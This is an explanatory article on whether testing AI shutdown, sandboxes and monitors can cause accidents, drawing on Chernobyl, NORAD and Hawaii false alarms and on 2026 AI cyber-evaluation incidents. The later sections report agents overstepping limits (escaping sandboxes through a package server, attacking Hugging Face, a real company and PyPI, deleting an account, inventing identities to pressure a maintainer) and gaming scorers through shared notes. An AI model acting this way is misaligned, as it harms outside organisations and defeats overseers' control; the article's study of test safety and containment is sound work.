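# Can testing AI shutdown and containment cause the failures it is meant to prevent?

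## Shutdown, containment and monitoring, and what it means to test them

Anyone who runs an advanced AI system needs a way to stop it (a shutdown mechanism, also called an off switch or kill switch), a way to confine it (a sandbox) and a way to see what it is doing (a monitor). These are all safeguards, as are two protections closer to the model. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and blocking classifiers are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A safeguard may not be needed for months, so people test it to find out whether it would work. But a test interferes with the system. Testers may switch protections off, run the system in a way nobody otherwise would, or forget to reconnect something afterwards, and this can lead to an accident that would not have happened without the test.

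### What each safeguard does

The safeguards matter most for agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as a model joined to software called a harness, which connects the model to files, accounts and tools and determines what the agent can do. Suppose a company uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, checks it against the order, updates the supplier's record and sends a payment instruction to the bank.

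A shutdown mechanism is any means of stopping that activity, such as ending the agent's processes, revoking its access, cutting its network links or withdrawing the model. In the invoice case, a clerk might revoke the agent's login to the bank. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts these interventions by level, from chips and buildings up through networks to software. At each level an operator can act narrowly or broadly, for example by disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. Broader actions disrupt more unrelated work.

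How hard this is depends on where the system runs. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable"), while a global one would be almost impossible. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, whom Hall also interviewed, suggested a keep-alive signal that each chip would need to receive every minute and would stop without.

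Stopping the agent also does not necessarily stop what it has already started. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes a payment workflow much like the one above. If the agent has already sent an instruction to another system, halting the agent may not cancel the payment, and somebody has to check whether the money has gone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had a similar concern in August 2026 when it advised organisations to be able to cut an agent's network access and its link to the model as well.

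A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. The company might first run its invoice agent on a copy of the records, with a dummy bank in place of the real one. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC describes a robust sandbox as one that controls what an agent can communicate with, both on its own machine and over a network. Sandboxes vary widely in strength. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the NCSC grades network restriction on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection with the model hosted locally, and grades the separation of the computing hardware in a similar way. The NCSC also warned that an agent might find a weakness in the sandbox and escape through it.

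A monitor is software, or a person, watching a model's reasoning, actions or network traffic to raise an alarm or block an action. For the invoice agent, it could be a program that holds any payment to an unfamiliar bank account until a clerk approves it. The clerk is then part of the safeguard, and people are not very reliable. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives one in ten as the usual assumed chance that an operator will fail to take the right action when a well-designed system calls for it, and one in a hundred as the best that exceptional care may achieve. Those figures are for industrial plant and may be too low or too high for a clerk approving payments, but they are a reasonable warning against assuming that a human check is enough.

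### Hidden faults and demands

A demand is an occasion when someone actually needs a safeguard. For example, the invoice agent starts paying a fraudster, and the clerk tries to revoke its login. A hidden fault is one that shows only on a demand or in a test. An engineer may have given the agent a second access key, which still works after the login is revoked. Until then, payments go through normally and the off switch is still on the clerk's screen, so nobody has reason to suspect the fault.

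Chemical plants have the same problem with their emergency trips. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from the regulator HSE, distinguishes two kinds of failure. A "safe" failure may trip the plant for no reason, which is annoying but visible. A "dangerous" failure may keep the trip from working in an emergency. If the system's own diagnostics can't detect this kind of failure, the probability that one is present rises until someone finds and repairs it.

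The size of the effect is easy to work out under a simple assumption. Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, take a component that fails at a constant rate λ and that operators test at intervals of length T. The probability that a test finds it broken is

p = 1 − exp(−λT),

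which is close to λT when λT is small. A fault that does arise has, on average, been there for half the interval. Take a safeguard that develops a hidden fault about once in ten years. With a test every year, the chance of finding it broken is about 9.5%, and a typical fault has then lain undiscovered for six months. After five years without a test the chance is about 39%.

Software does not corrode, so a constant failure rate fits an AI safeguard only roughly. But Kim and colleagues also include in the failure rate, λ, human errors that disable a component between tests, and this part of the model applies well to AI safeguards. Faults in an off switch or a sandbox are likely to come from changes, such as a new tool for the agent or an edited network rule. If developers alter a system every week, testing it after each change may therefore matter more than testing it on fixed dates. An executive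 order that California's governor issued in September 2026 also calls for ongoing, independent checks of shutdown mechanisms, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*.

A safety system can pass a test and still be faulty. HSE inspectors have found that periodic tests sometimes miss dangerous faults. A test would destroy some components (HSE's example is the powder canisters that suppress explosions), others cannot undergo the usual test while the plant is running, and sometimes the test method cannot detect every kind of failure. Similarly, an off switch that stops one idle AI agent in a test may still fail when a hundred agents are busy.

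### Proof tests, drills and capability evaluations

People use the word "test" for three activities that carry quite different dangers.

A proof test shows whether a safeguard would work if somebody needed it. The tester creates an artificial demand and checks the result. For example, the clerk revokes the agent's login, and an engineer checks that the agent can no longer reach the bank. An article in Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stand down and then confirms that it has lost its access and is doing nothing more. In the process industries, this would count as a proof test because it tests the equipment.

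A drill tests people and procedures. Staff rehearse who notices the problem, who may order a shutdown and whom they must telephone, all without touching a live system. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on one such tabletop exercise, in which participants had to recommend a response to the US President during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent. A proof test of a switch would not have revealed this. Disagreements about authority may well be more common obstacles in practice than technical ones. According to Financial Express, Oren Perez's paper *The Law of Stop* examined 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable stop in roughly 80% of them. In four out of five of those cases, Perez judged the missing element to be legal rather than technical, though others might classify the cases differently.

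A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Evaluators often switch off some safeguards, because they learn little about a model's ability if it declines the task, and they rely on the sandbox to contain the model. The evaluation therefore tests the sandbox too, even if nobody intends it to, and is likely to be a harder test than ordinary use. Without safeguards such as refusal training or classifiers, the model attempts things they would have prevented. If the task is to find weaknesses in computer systems, the model may also find weaknesses in the sandbox, which is itself a computer system. The model may also engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, and this can involve breaking out of the sandbox.

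HSE's engineers point out that when an ordinary control system fails, it can raise the rate of demands on the safety system behind it, which increases the overall chance of an accident even though the safety system is no worse than before. Switching off a model's refusals can likewise raise the rate of demands on a sandbox, and with it the chance of an accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls isolating them from the internet and reached another company's systems. The NCSC has since issued a statement on "incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations".

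### Revealing a failure and causing one

A test-caused incident is harm, or a loss of control, that would not have occurred without the test. This excludes incidents that a test reveals but that would have occurred anyway.

Suppose the company tests the monitor on its invoice agent. An engineer feeds in a few suspicious payments, checks the log to see whether the monitor caught them, and notices that the agent has been paying one supplier twice since April. The test revealed the double payments, which would have happened without it. Now suppose the engineer turns off the monitor's payment hold for an hour to test the off switch without interruptions. During that hour, a forged invoice arrives and the agent pays it. The hold would have caught the payment, so the test caused the loss.

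Kim and colleagues use the same distinction in their calculations. To judge whether a test is worth running, they weigh the risk "detected" by the test against the risk "caused" by it. The detected risk comes from failures that arose before the test and that the test reveals.

Some tests both reveal a fault and cause damage. Suppose a sandbox has had a hole in it for a year, and during a capability evaluation a model goes through the hole and damages somebody else's server. The evaluation revealed a fault that was already there, but it also caused the damage if no model in ordinary use would have looked for the hole. Whether a test caused the damage is often a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the test. A model might have found the hole later and done more damage.

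### Five routes from a test to an accident

Kim and colleagues list four kinds of harm that a test can do in a nuclear plant: it can set off a trip, wear out equipment, leave a component wrongly configured, or keep a component out of service while the test lasts. They say the list is incomplete. Rearranging it somewhat and adding one item that matters a good deal for AI gives five routes by which a test can cause harm.

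One is that testers remove a protection for the test, and something goes wrong while it is missing, as happened with the forged invoice. The usual remedy is a compensating measure, which is a temporary replacement for the protection, such as a second clerk who approves every payment by hand for that hour.

A test can also cause an accident by putting the system in an abnormal configuration, a state that people use for testing but not in normal operation. Examples include turning safeguards off, giving an agent special permissions, and running far more copies of it than usual. Even with every protection in place, the agent may then do things that nobody has seen it do, because nobody has run it that way before. Careful testers therefore set an abort criterion beforehand, a condition under which they will stop the test.

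A safeguard's own action can also cause harm. Operators of pressurised water reactors periodically test the valves that shut off the main steam line by closing each one slightly, typically by 10%. Sometimes an operator's error or a failure of the test equipment closes a valve completely. The reactor then loses some of its means of removing heat and needs its protection systems. An off switch can do similar harm if it stops the invoice agent halfway through a batch, with some suppliers paid and no record of which. Feldgoise and colleagues' warning about broad interventions also applies, since testing a data centre's main switch would stop every other customer's work too.

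A test may also change the system or the people who run it. Testing can wear machinery. Kim, Martorell and colleagues, in *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, distinguish the stress of standing by from the stress of starting up, and frequent tests add start-up stress to equipment that would otherwise suffer mainly standby stress. An AI system may learn from being tested. If an agent keeps training while its operators repeatedly stop it, it could learn to avoid being stopped, or to seek it. Researchers call an agent that does neither interruptible. A model may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that it judges, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. If this changes its behaviour, the test result is a poor guide to how it behaves in normal use. Staff who have sat through many test alarms may dismiss the next one without checking whether it is real.

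Finally, the testers may fail to put things back. Restoration is the checked return to normal operation after a test or a stop, and people skip the check. Kim and colleagues describe an operator who closes two normally open valves for a test and forgets to reopen them. The plant had two valves so that it could tolerate the failure of one, but a single lapse disabled both. In the invoice example, the engineer would forget to turn the payment hold back on. The off switch would have passed its test, but the monitor would have a new fault that stays hidden until the next test or the next forged invoice.

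## Accidents caused by safety tests in other industries

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 happened during a test of a safety feature. In 1979 and 2018, tests of American warning systems led people to believe that missiles were on their way. Official investigators examined all three accidents in enough detail to show which of the five routes each one took and what might have prevented it.

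### The run-down test at Chernobyl

The fullest official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's safety advisers wrote it to correct their 1986 report, which had relied on what Soviet officials told them. It also reprints the findings of two Soviet expert groups.

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the reactor stops, so pumps have to keep pushing water through the core. If the station lost its electricity supply, diesel generators would take over, but not immediately. The designers of Chernobyl's reactors proposed powering the pumps in the meantime with the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops and can still generate some electricity. Reactor No. 4 entered service in December 1983 before anyone had shown that this worked.

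Engineers had good reason to run the test because it had already revealed a hidden fault. When they tried it on reactor No. 3 in 1982, the turbine could not supply adequate current for long enough. They modified the generator's controls and tested again in 1984 and 1985. The April 1986 test continued this series.

Operators began to reduce the power in the early hours of 25 April. By about 04:00 the reactor was producing 1,600 megawatts of heat, half its full output. At 14:00 they isolated the emergency core cooling system, which supplies water to the core after a serious leak, because the test programme required it. The grid controller in Kiev then asked them to delay the rest of the reduction. The reactor ran at half power for another nine hours, with its emergency cooling still isolated, until the operators resumed the reduction at 23:10.

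After a reactor's power falls, xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the core and pulls the power down further. At 00:28 on 26 April, while the operators were switching from one automatic control system to another, the power dropped from about 500 megawatts to 30. To raise it again, they withdrew control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction. By about 01:00 they had reached 200 megawatts and could get no higher. That was less than a third of the planned level, which the IAEA gives as 700 megawatts and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International gives as about 30% of full power, or roughly 960 megawatts. The staff went ahead anyway and changed the test to suit the conditions. They also blocked an automatic shutdown that would have followed when both turbines stopped, and left another, triggered by the water level, at a laxer setting than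 the rules required.

Running at 200 megawatts with so few rods in the core was dangerous. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so in this type of reactor boiling can speed up the reaction, which produces more heat and more boiling. Other effects normally outweigh this one, but they no longer did with most of the rods out. The cooling water was also entering the core only about 3°C below its boiling point. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and a calculation after the accident put the figure at about 8. The operators probably did not know this. They had no convenient display of the number, and the computer that calculated it was some 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

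At 01:23:04 the operators cut off the steam to the turbine, and the turbine and four of the eight main pumps began to slow down. According to one of the Soviet groups, no reading required action for the next 36 seconds. Then the engineer at the reactor controls pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the group could not establish.

The button sent the rods down into the core. Most of them had a length of graphite beneath the absorbing section, and a fully withdrawn rod had 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. As the rods started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Because graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there sped up before the absorbing sections arrived. Full insertion would have taken 18 seconds, but the rods jammed about halfway. Instruments registered a runaway reaction after three seconds and a burst fuel channel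 after nine.

The IAEA's advisers call the descending rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and say that nobody knows for certain what started the power surge. In three Soviet computer models, the rods shifted the reaction to the bottom of the core and raised the power, but the surge ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level. None of the models reproduced the alarms that the instruments recorded after three seconds.

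### Who was to blame, and what would have helped

In 1986 the Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident blamed the operators almost entirely, and the IAEA's advisers largely accepted it. Six years later the advisers withdrew several of the charges. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts or using all eight pumps at once. The chief engineer had authorised isolating the emergency cooling. Normal procedures required the operators to block the turbine-related shutdown at such low power.

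The IAEA's advisers now put much more weight on the design, above all on the rods and on the tendency of boiling to speed up the reaction. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the rods' effect on the reaction in 1983, and the chief design engineer told other plants about it and promised changes, but made none. The advisers still criticised the operators for withdrawing too many rods and, most severely, for changing the test on the spot. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer, disputed part of this revised account in Nuclear Engineering International, denying that the high flow of water had caused boiling at the bottom of the core. He had an obvious interest in clearing the operators, though the evidence had already moved in their favour on several other points.

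The safety test at Chernobyl did its damage mainly by putting the reactor in an abnormal configuration in which the shutdown itself was harmful. People often blame the protections that operators had switched off, but the IAEA's advisers concluded that the missing emergency cooling made no difference to the accident. The shutdown that operators had blocked would probably not have saved the reactor either, since it would have driven the same rods into the core about half a minute earlier. Nobody reconnected the emergency cooling when the grid controller postponed the test. This did no harm that night, but a leak during the nine-hour delay could have been very serious.

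An abort criterion helps only if the testers can still stop safely when they reach it. The Chernobyl staff could have agreed beforehand to cancel the test if they could not hold the planned power, and the IAEA's advisers say that a test should stop when its procedure fails. But to abandon the test, the operators would have had to shut the reactor down, and the Soviet commission thought that from about 00:30 the emergency shutdown would have damaged the core.

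Changing the rods would have been a better single remedy. Within about six weeks of the accident, the designers announced that they would reset the upper stops so that the rods always remained 1.2 metres inside the core. If they had done this after the discovery at Ignalina, the shutdown button would probably have slowed the reaction from the start. The test might still have been unsafe, because a failed pump or a burst channel could have set off a similar accident in a reactor in that state.

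The test caused the explosion at Chernobyl, but the shutdown system had a hidden fault that could have destroyed a reactor during some later shutdown. The Soviet commission pointed out that an ordinary automatic power reduction could have brought the reactor to much the same condition within about an hour, and that shutting it down then might have had the same result. A proof test under normal conditions would probably have missed the fault, because its effect depended on how far out the control rods were and how power was distributed in the core.

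### Two tests that people took for attacks

NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, was upgrading its computers in 1979. According to the U.S. Space Force, a test planned for that November was to simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system, using hundreds of artificial launch messages. On 9 November the command reported a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes how the news woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He was about to ring the President when he learned that the warning was false.

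According to the National Security Archive, the apparent attack came from software that NORAD was testing at the time, and newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape were a distortion. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that the investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

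The false alarm occurred because the system was in an abnormal configuration, in which simulated data shared equipment, or at least some connection, with the real warning system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, says that false warnings in this period led to an alert of the country's nuclear retaliatory forces. The danger came from the alarm itself, since a human or automatic response to it could have been far worse than the failure of one test.

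In his letter, Hartinger also mentions a test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain, the site of the command's warning computers. Of the changes, this was the most likely to have prevented the accident. It would have worked whatever the cause, because simulated messages cannot reach a live system that has no connection to the test. The plan for November had relied on a backup that was meant to be off-line, which was not enough. GAO (1985) later attributed several false warnings to a malfunctioning chip and lax test procedures.

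During a drill in Hawaii, a false missile warning went out to the public. In *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, a report to the state's emergency management agency, Oliveira (2018) describes how staff at the agency's warning centre were practising a 20-step checklist during a change of shift. They pretended to sound the sirens and close the steel doors, but they used the real alert software. Its menu offered a test alert, which went to the agency's own staff, and a missile alert, which went to everybody. One worker chose the missile alert and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. Phones across the state received a message telling people to seek shelter and stating that this was not a drill.

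The worker said that he had thought the attack was real, which suggests that he did not click the wrong item by mistake, even though the two items were in the same menu. The recorded message that opened the drill began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", which all his colleagues heard. But the recording also contained the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL", as McGinnis (2018), an official of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*. Oliveira records that, according to colleagues, the worker had confused drills with real events at least twice before. In its final report, the FCC accepted that he believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

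If the worker believed the attack was real, a clearer menu would probably not have stopped him. Oliveira recommended a confirmation message asking whether the user wanted to send a "Real World" alert, and this worker would have said yes. McGinnis proposed a better remedy, requiring a second officer to approve the alert. That would have prevented the false alert, because only one person in the room had misunderstood. But a second approval would delay the warning in a real attack, when people may have only minutes to find shelter. A separate practice computer would also have helped, unless the worker had left it to use the real one.

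The accident came mainly from the safeguard's own action, and poor restoration made it worse. Within two minutes, staff were telling callers that the alert was false. The first authoritative denial came on social media after 13 minutes, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The official correction took 38 minutes. The software's cancel command stopped the alert from reaching more phones but sent nothing to those that already had it. The checklist contained no procedure for a false alarm, although the agency's planners had noticed that it needed an "all clear". Staff also wrongly believed that they had to consult the federal emergency agency first. The agency then suspended all missile drills until the investigation was over, so it also lost the benefit of further tests during that time.

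### How often tests go wrong

A list of cases like the valves left closed at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the maintenance command that took Facebook offline in 2021 cannot show how often tests cause harm, because nobody investigates tests that pass without incident. For nuclear plants, a fair comparison would weigh the share of reactor trips that happen during testing and maintenance against the number of hidden faults that testing finds. The investigations of these accidents had a different purpose, and their findings don't provide either figure.

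They do contain some partial counts. The Hawaiian staff had practised the missile checklist successfully 26 times before the false alert, according to Oliveira, which makes one bad run in 27, or about 4%. That is a very rough estimate, partly because different shifts ran the drill in different ways. It is still useful for judging how much comfort the staff could have taken from their record beforehand. If each run has a chance q of going wrong, independently of the others, the probability of n good runs in a row is

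(1 − q)ⁿ.

A drill that goes wrong one time in twenty has about a 26% chance of passing 26 times in a row. Being reasonably sure that the true failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure, because a drill with a 1% failure rate would have only a 5% chance of such a record. A couple of dozen successes are therefore weak evidence that a test is safe, especially when a failure would alarm a whole state.

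The Chernobyl run-down tests give a different reason to be cautious about judging tests by their accidents. In 1982, a test showed that a planned emergency power supply did not work well enough. Without that test, the engineers would have gone on relying on the supply. In 1986, another test in the series destroyed a reactor. Both results belong in a comparison of the benefits and harms of testing, although one example of each is too few to estimate how often either occurs, and the series is famous only because of the accident.

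### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The lesson about stopping safely applies fairly directly to AI. Before operators test an agent, they should know whether they can safely stop it in every state the test may produce, including halfway through a job. Otherwise they may meet their criterion for aborting the test and find that shutting the agent down makes things worse.

Separating the test from the real system is just as important. If a company tests its invoice agent with a dummy bank, the agent should have no password for the real one, since a label saying "test" gives little protection. The Hawaiian worker thought an exercise was real. A model might make the opposite mistake and interfere with a real company's computers because it judges them to be part of the test.

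The comparison fails where an AI system can adapt. A reactor doesn't learn from a test, has no goal that a shutdown would frustrate, and doesn't look for a way around its control rods. The effect that engineers saw at Ignalina in 1983 still existed three years later, but a test result for an AI model can go out of date much sooner because the model may change whenever its developers retrain it.

Rare faults are also more dangerous when a system searches for them. Suppose a sandbox has a thousand possible exits and one of them is open. A process that tries one exit at random has a 0.1% chance of getting out, but an agent that tries every exit will find the open one. Nuclear engineers can often treat a fault as harmless until an unlucky combination of events exposes it, but people testing a capable agent should assume that it may find the fault during the test.

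A reactor also cannot distinguish a test from an emergency, so engineers can expect a shutdown system that works in a test to work in an emergency under the same physical conditions. That inference is weaker for an AI model, which may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

AI developers have one large advantage over nuclear operators. They can copy a model, test the copy on isolated hardware and start again if something goes wrong, whereas nobody could build a second Chernobyl to find out what its shutdown button did at low power. Developers can therefore run many tests without involving a live system, where a nuclear operator would need a working plant. This helps only to the extent that the copy behaves in the artificial environment as the original would in the real one.

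## AI safety tests that caused incidents in 2026

In the first seven months of 2026, AI models under test attacked outside organisations, or tried to, in at least six incidents. OpenAI was responsible for one of the tests, Anthropic for four, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for one. All six tests evaluated cybersecurity capabilities, and in each the testers had switched off some safeguards. Most of the available information about the incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests, though outside investigators have examined part of the OpenAI case.

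### OpenAI's evaluation and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent is given software with a particular weakness and has to turn it into a working attack. OpenAI uses the results of such tests to decide what protections a model needs before release. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and a research model that it had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release.

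According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. They also lacked the products' system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and the second model that reviews risky actions. Containment therefore depended mostly on the sandbox. OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" when it first disclosed the incident on 21 July. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages through an internal server that fetched them from outside.

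Agents in training runs had begun leaving one another notes on this server in May, and some got onto the internet through it. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of it. Staff looked into an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. They replaced the server after another alert on 5 July, and evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The next day, agents found a new way to leave notes. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each supposed to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents used a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

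Some agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package server and reached the internet. There they found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left exposed. Early on 11 July, one agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data. Another agent repeated this and posted the method, and hundreds more stopped what they were doing to join. About 700 eventually took part, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack.

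Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, so nobody can credit a safeguard with stopping them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert showed that agents were tampering with OpenAI's systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. On 20 July, 12 days after agents in these runs first reached the internet, the two companies realised that they were probably dealing with the same attack.

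The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator access to part of its computing infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also used four accounts at other services. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

OpenAI first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting answers produced this way, without breaking into a company.

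### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents across six test runs. In September, Anthropic's longer assessment of the models' behaviour added a fourth incident, from a single run in January.

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Anthropic uses them to measure a model's cyber ability before release. The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the released versions. Irregular, an outside firm, built the test environments. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. Both companies believed this, but the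 connection was open because of a misunderstanding between them.

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model made a mistake with network addresses that cut it off from its target, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried to end the run. The command failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software. The model tried seven more times over the rest of the run. Between attempts, it searched for other machines, took administrator control of one that belonged to an outsider, collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

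In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In one run, it also deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One firm's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's database.

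The remaining incident involved a research model that Anthropic has not released. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic started its search on 23 July and found the first three incidents the next day. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest attack dated from April. The first search missed the January incident because it had left out a set of transcripts. Staff found that incident in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found nothing else as serious. Irregular opened its own investigation and, in a statement carried by Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering,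 embedding malicious code*, promised a white paper.

The first search covered 141,006 runs, so six bad runs is a rate of about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to the risk because the total includes every run that Anthropic thought could have reached the internet. The danger was probably concentrated in a much smaller number of runs, where the model could actually reach the internet and had run out of things to try.

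### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI was testing whether models could carry out cyberattacks, and it let them use the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. According to the legal news service Out-Law, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

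The tests ran from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, covers 122 attempts at two challenges and lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer.

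On 28 July, AISI staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems. They opened an investigation within an hour, according to Cyber Daily, and ended the tests. The attempts had failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour was more severe than the institute had expected.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, nearly two thousand times Anthropic's rate. Most of that gap probably comes from how the two organisations counted. AISI's figure covers a couple of challenges in which every agent had internet access, while Anthropic's covers a very large mix of tests. AISI's figure is more relevant to someone planning a long, open-ended cyber test with a live internet connection, though it comes from very few challenges.

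### How the agents got out, and why they tried

The way out was different in each organisation's tests. At OpenAI, it was a software flaw that neither the company nor the software's maker knew about. Checking beforehand that the sandbox had no internet connection would not have revealed the flaw. But agents had already taken over the server containing it in June, so the server was a known weak spot.

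Anthropic's open connection was a much simpler fault. Anthropic says that carefully validating the internet paths before the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. AISI had no barrier in place and relied on the agents to behave acceptably on the open internet, but it had not spelled out what acceptable behavior meant.

The false statement in Anthropic's prompts probably made matters worse, because it gave a model a ready explanation for anything real it came across. But it can't account for everything. Mythos 5 and the research model kept describing the internet as a simulation, but Opus 4.7, which had read the same kind of statement, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated.

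An unsolvable task is the most consistent factor. Two of Anthropic's models had lost their targets, and Opus 4.7 went after the real company only when about 1,800 actions had failed to produce the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%) have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

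Some of this effect may be due to time. An agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task keeps trying, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Either way, the implication for testers is much the same, because an agent with no legitimate way to finish or give up will spend its remaining time trying illegitimate ones.

Anthropic tested this by rerunning the research model from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns in every rerun. The test covered only one point in one model's transcript, but the result is striking, and such an instruction takes almost no effort to add.

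### How much the configuration mattered

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model would compromise infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. It compared the light, generic system prompts it uses for research models with the system prompt and harness of its coding product, Codex. In preliminary experiments, the Codex set-up could cut such behaviour to less than 1% of the baseline. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI gives a reduction of more than a hundredfold for ChatGPT's harness and prompt.

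If this result holds up, choices unrelated to a model's abilities can make it far more dangerous in a test than in a product. But OpenAI measured the effect alone, on its own models, after an incident it was responsible for. It reports the ratio without the baseline rate or the number of runs, and says only that the behaviour "can" fall this far. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result can't show which of them mattered. The result also doesn't show whether the effect would last for days among thousands of agents that can read one another's messages.

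A hundredfold reduction may also be too small for a large test. Suppose that 20,000 agents are running and that each has, independently, a 1% chance of attacking something out of scope. On average 200 of them will do so. With the chance cut to 0.01%, the average falls to two, and the probability of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

Most of the 700 agents at OpenAI joined an attack that a few others had begun, so a better prompt might have prevented the attack by stopping those few. But if one agent with a working method was enough to recruit the rest, a better prompt might have made little difference.

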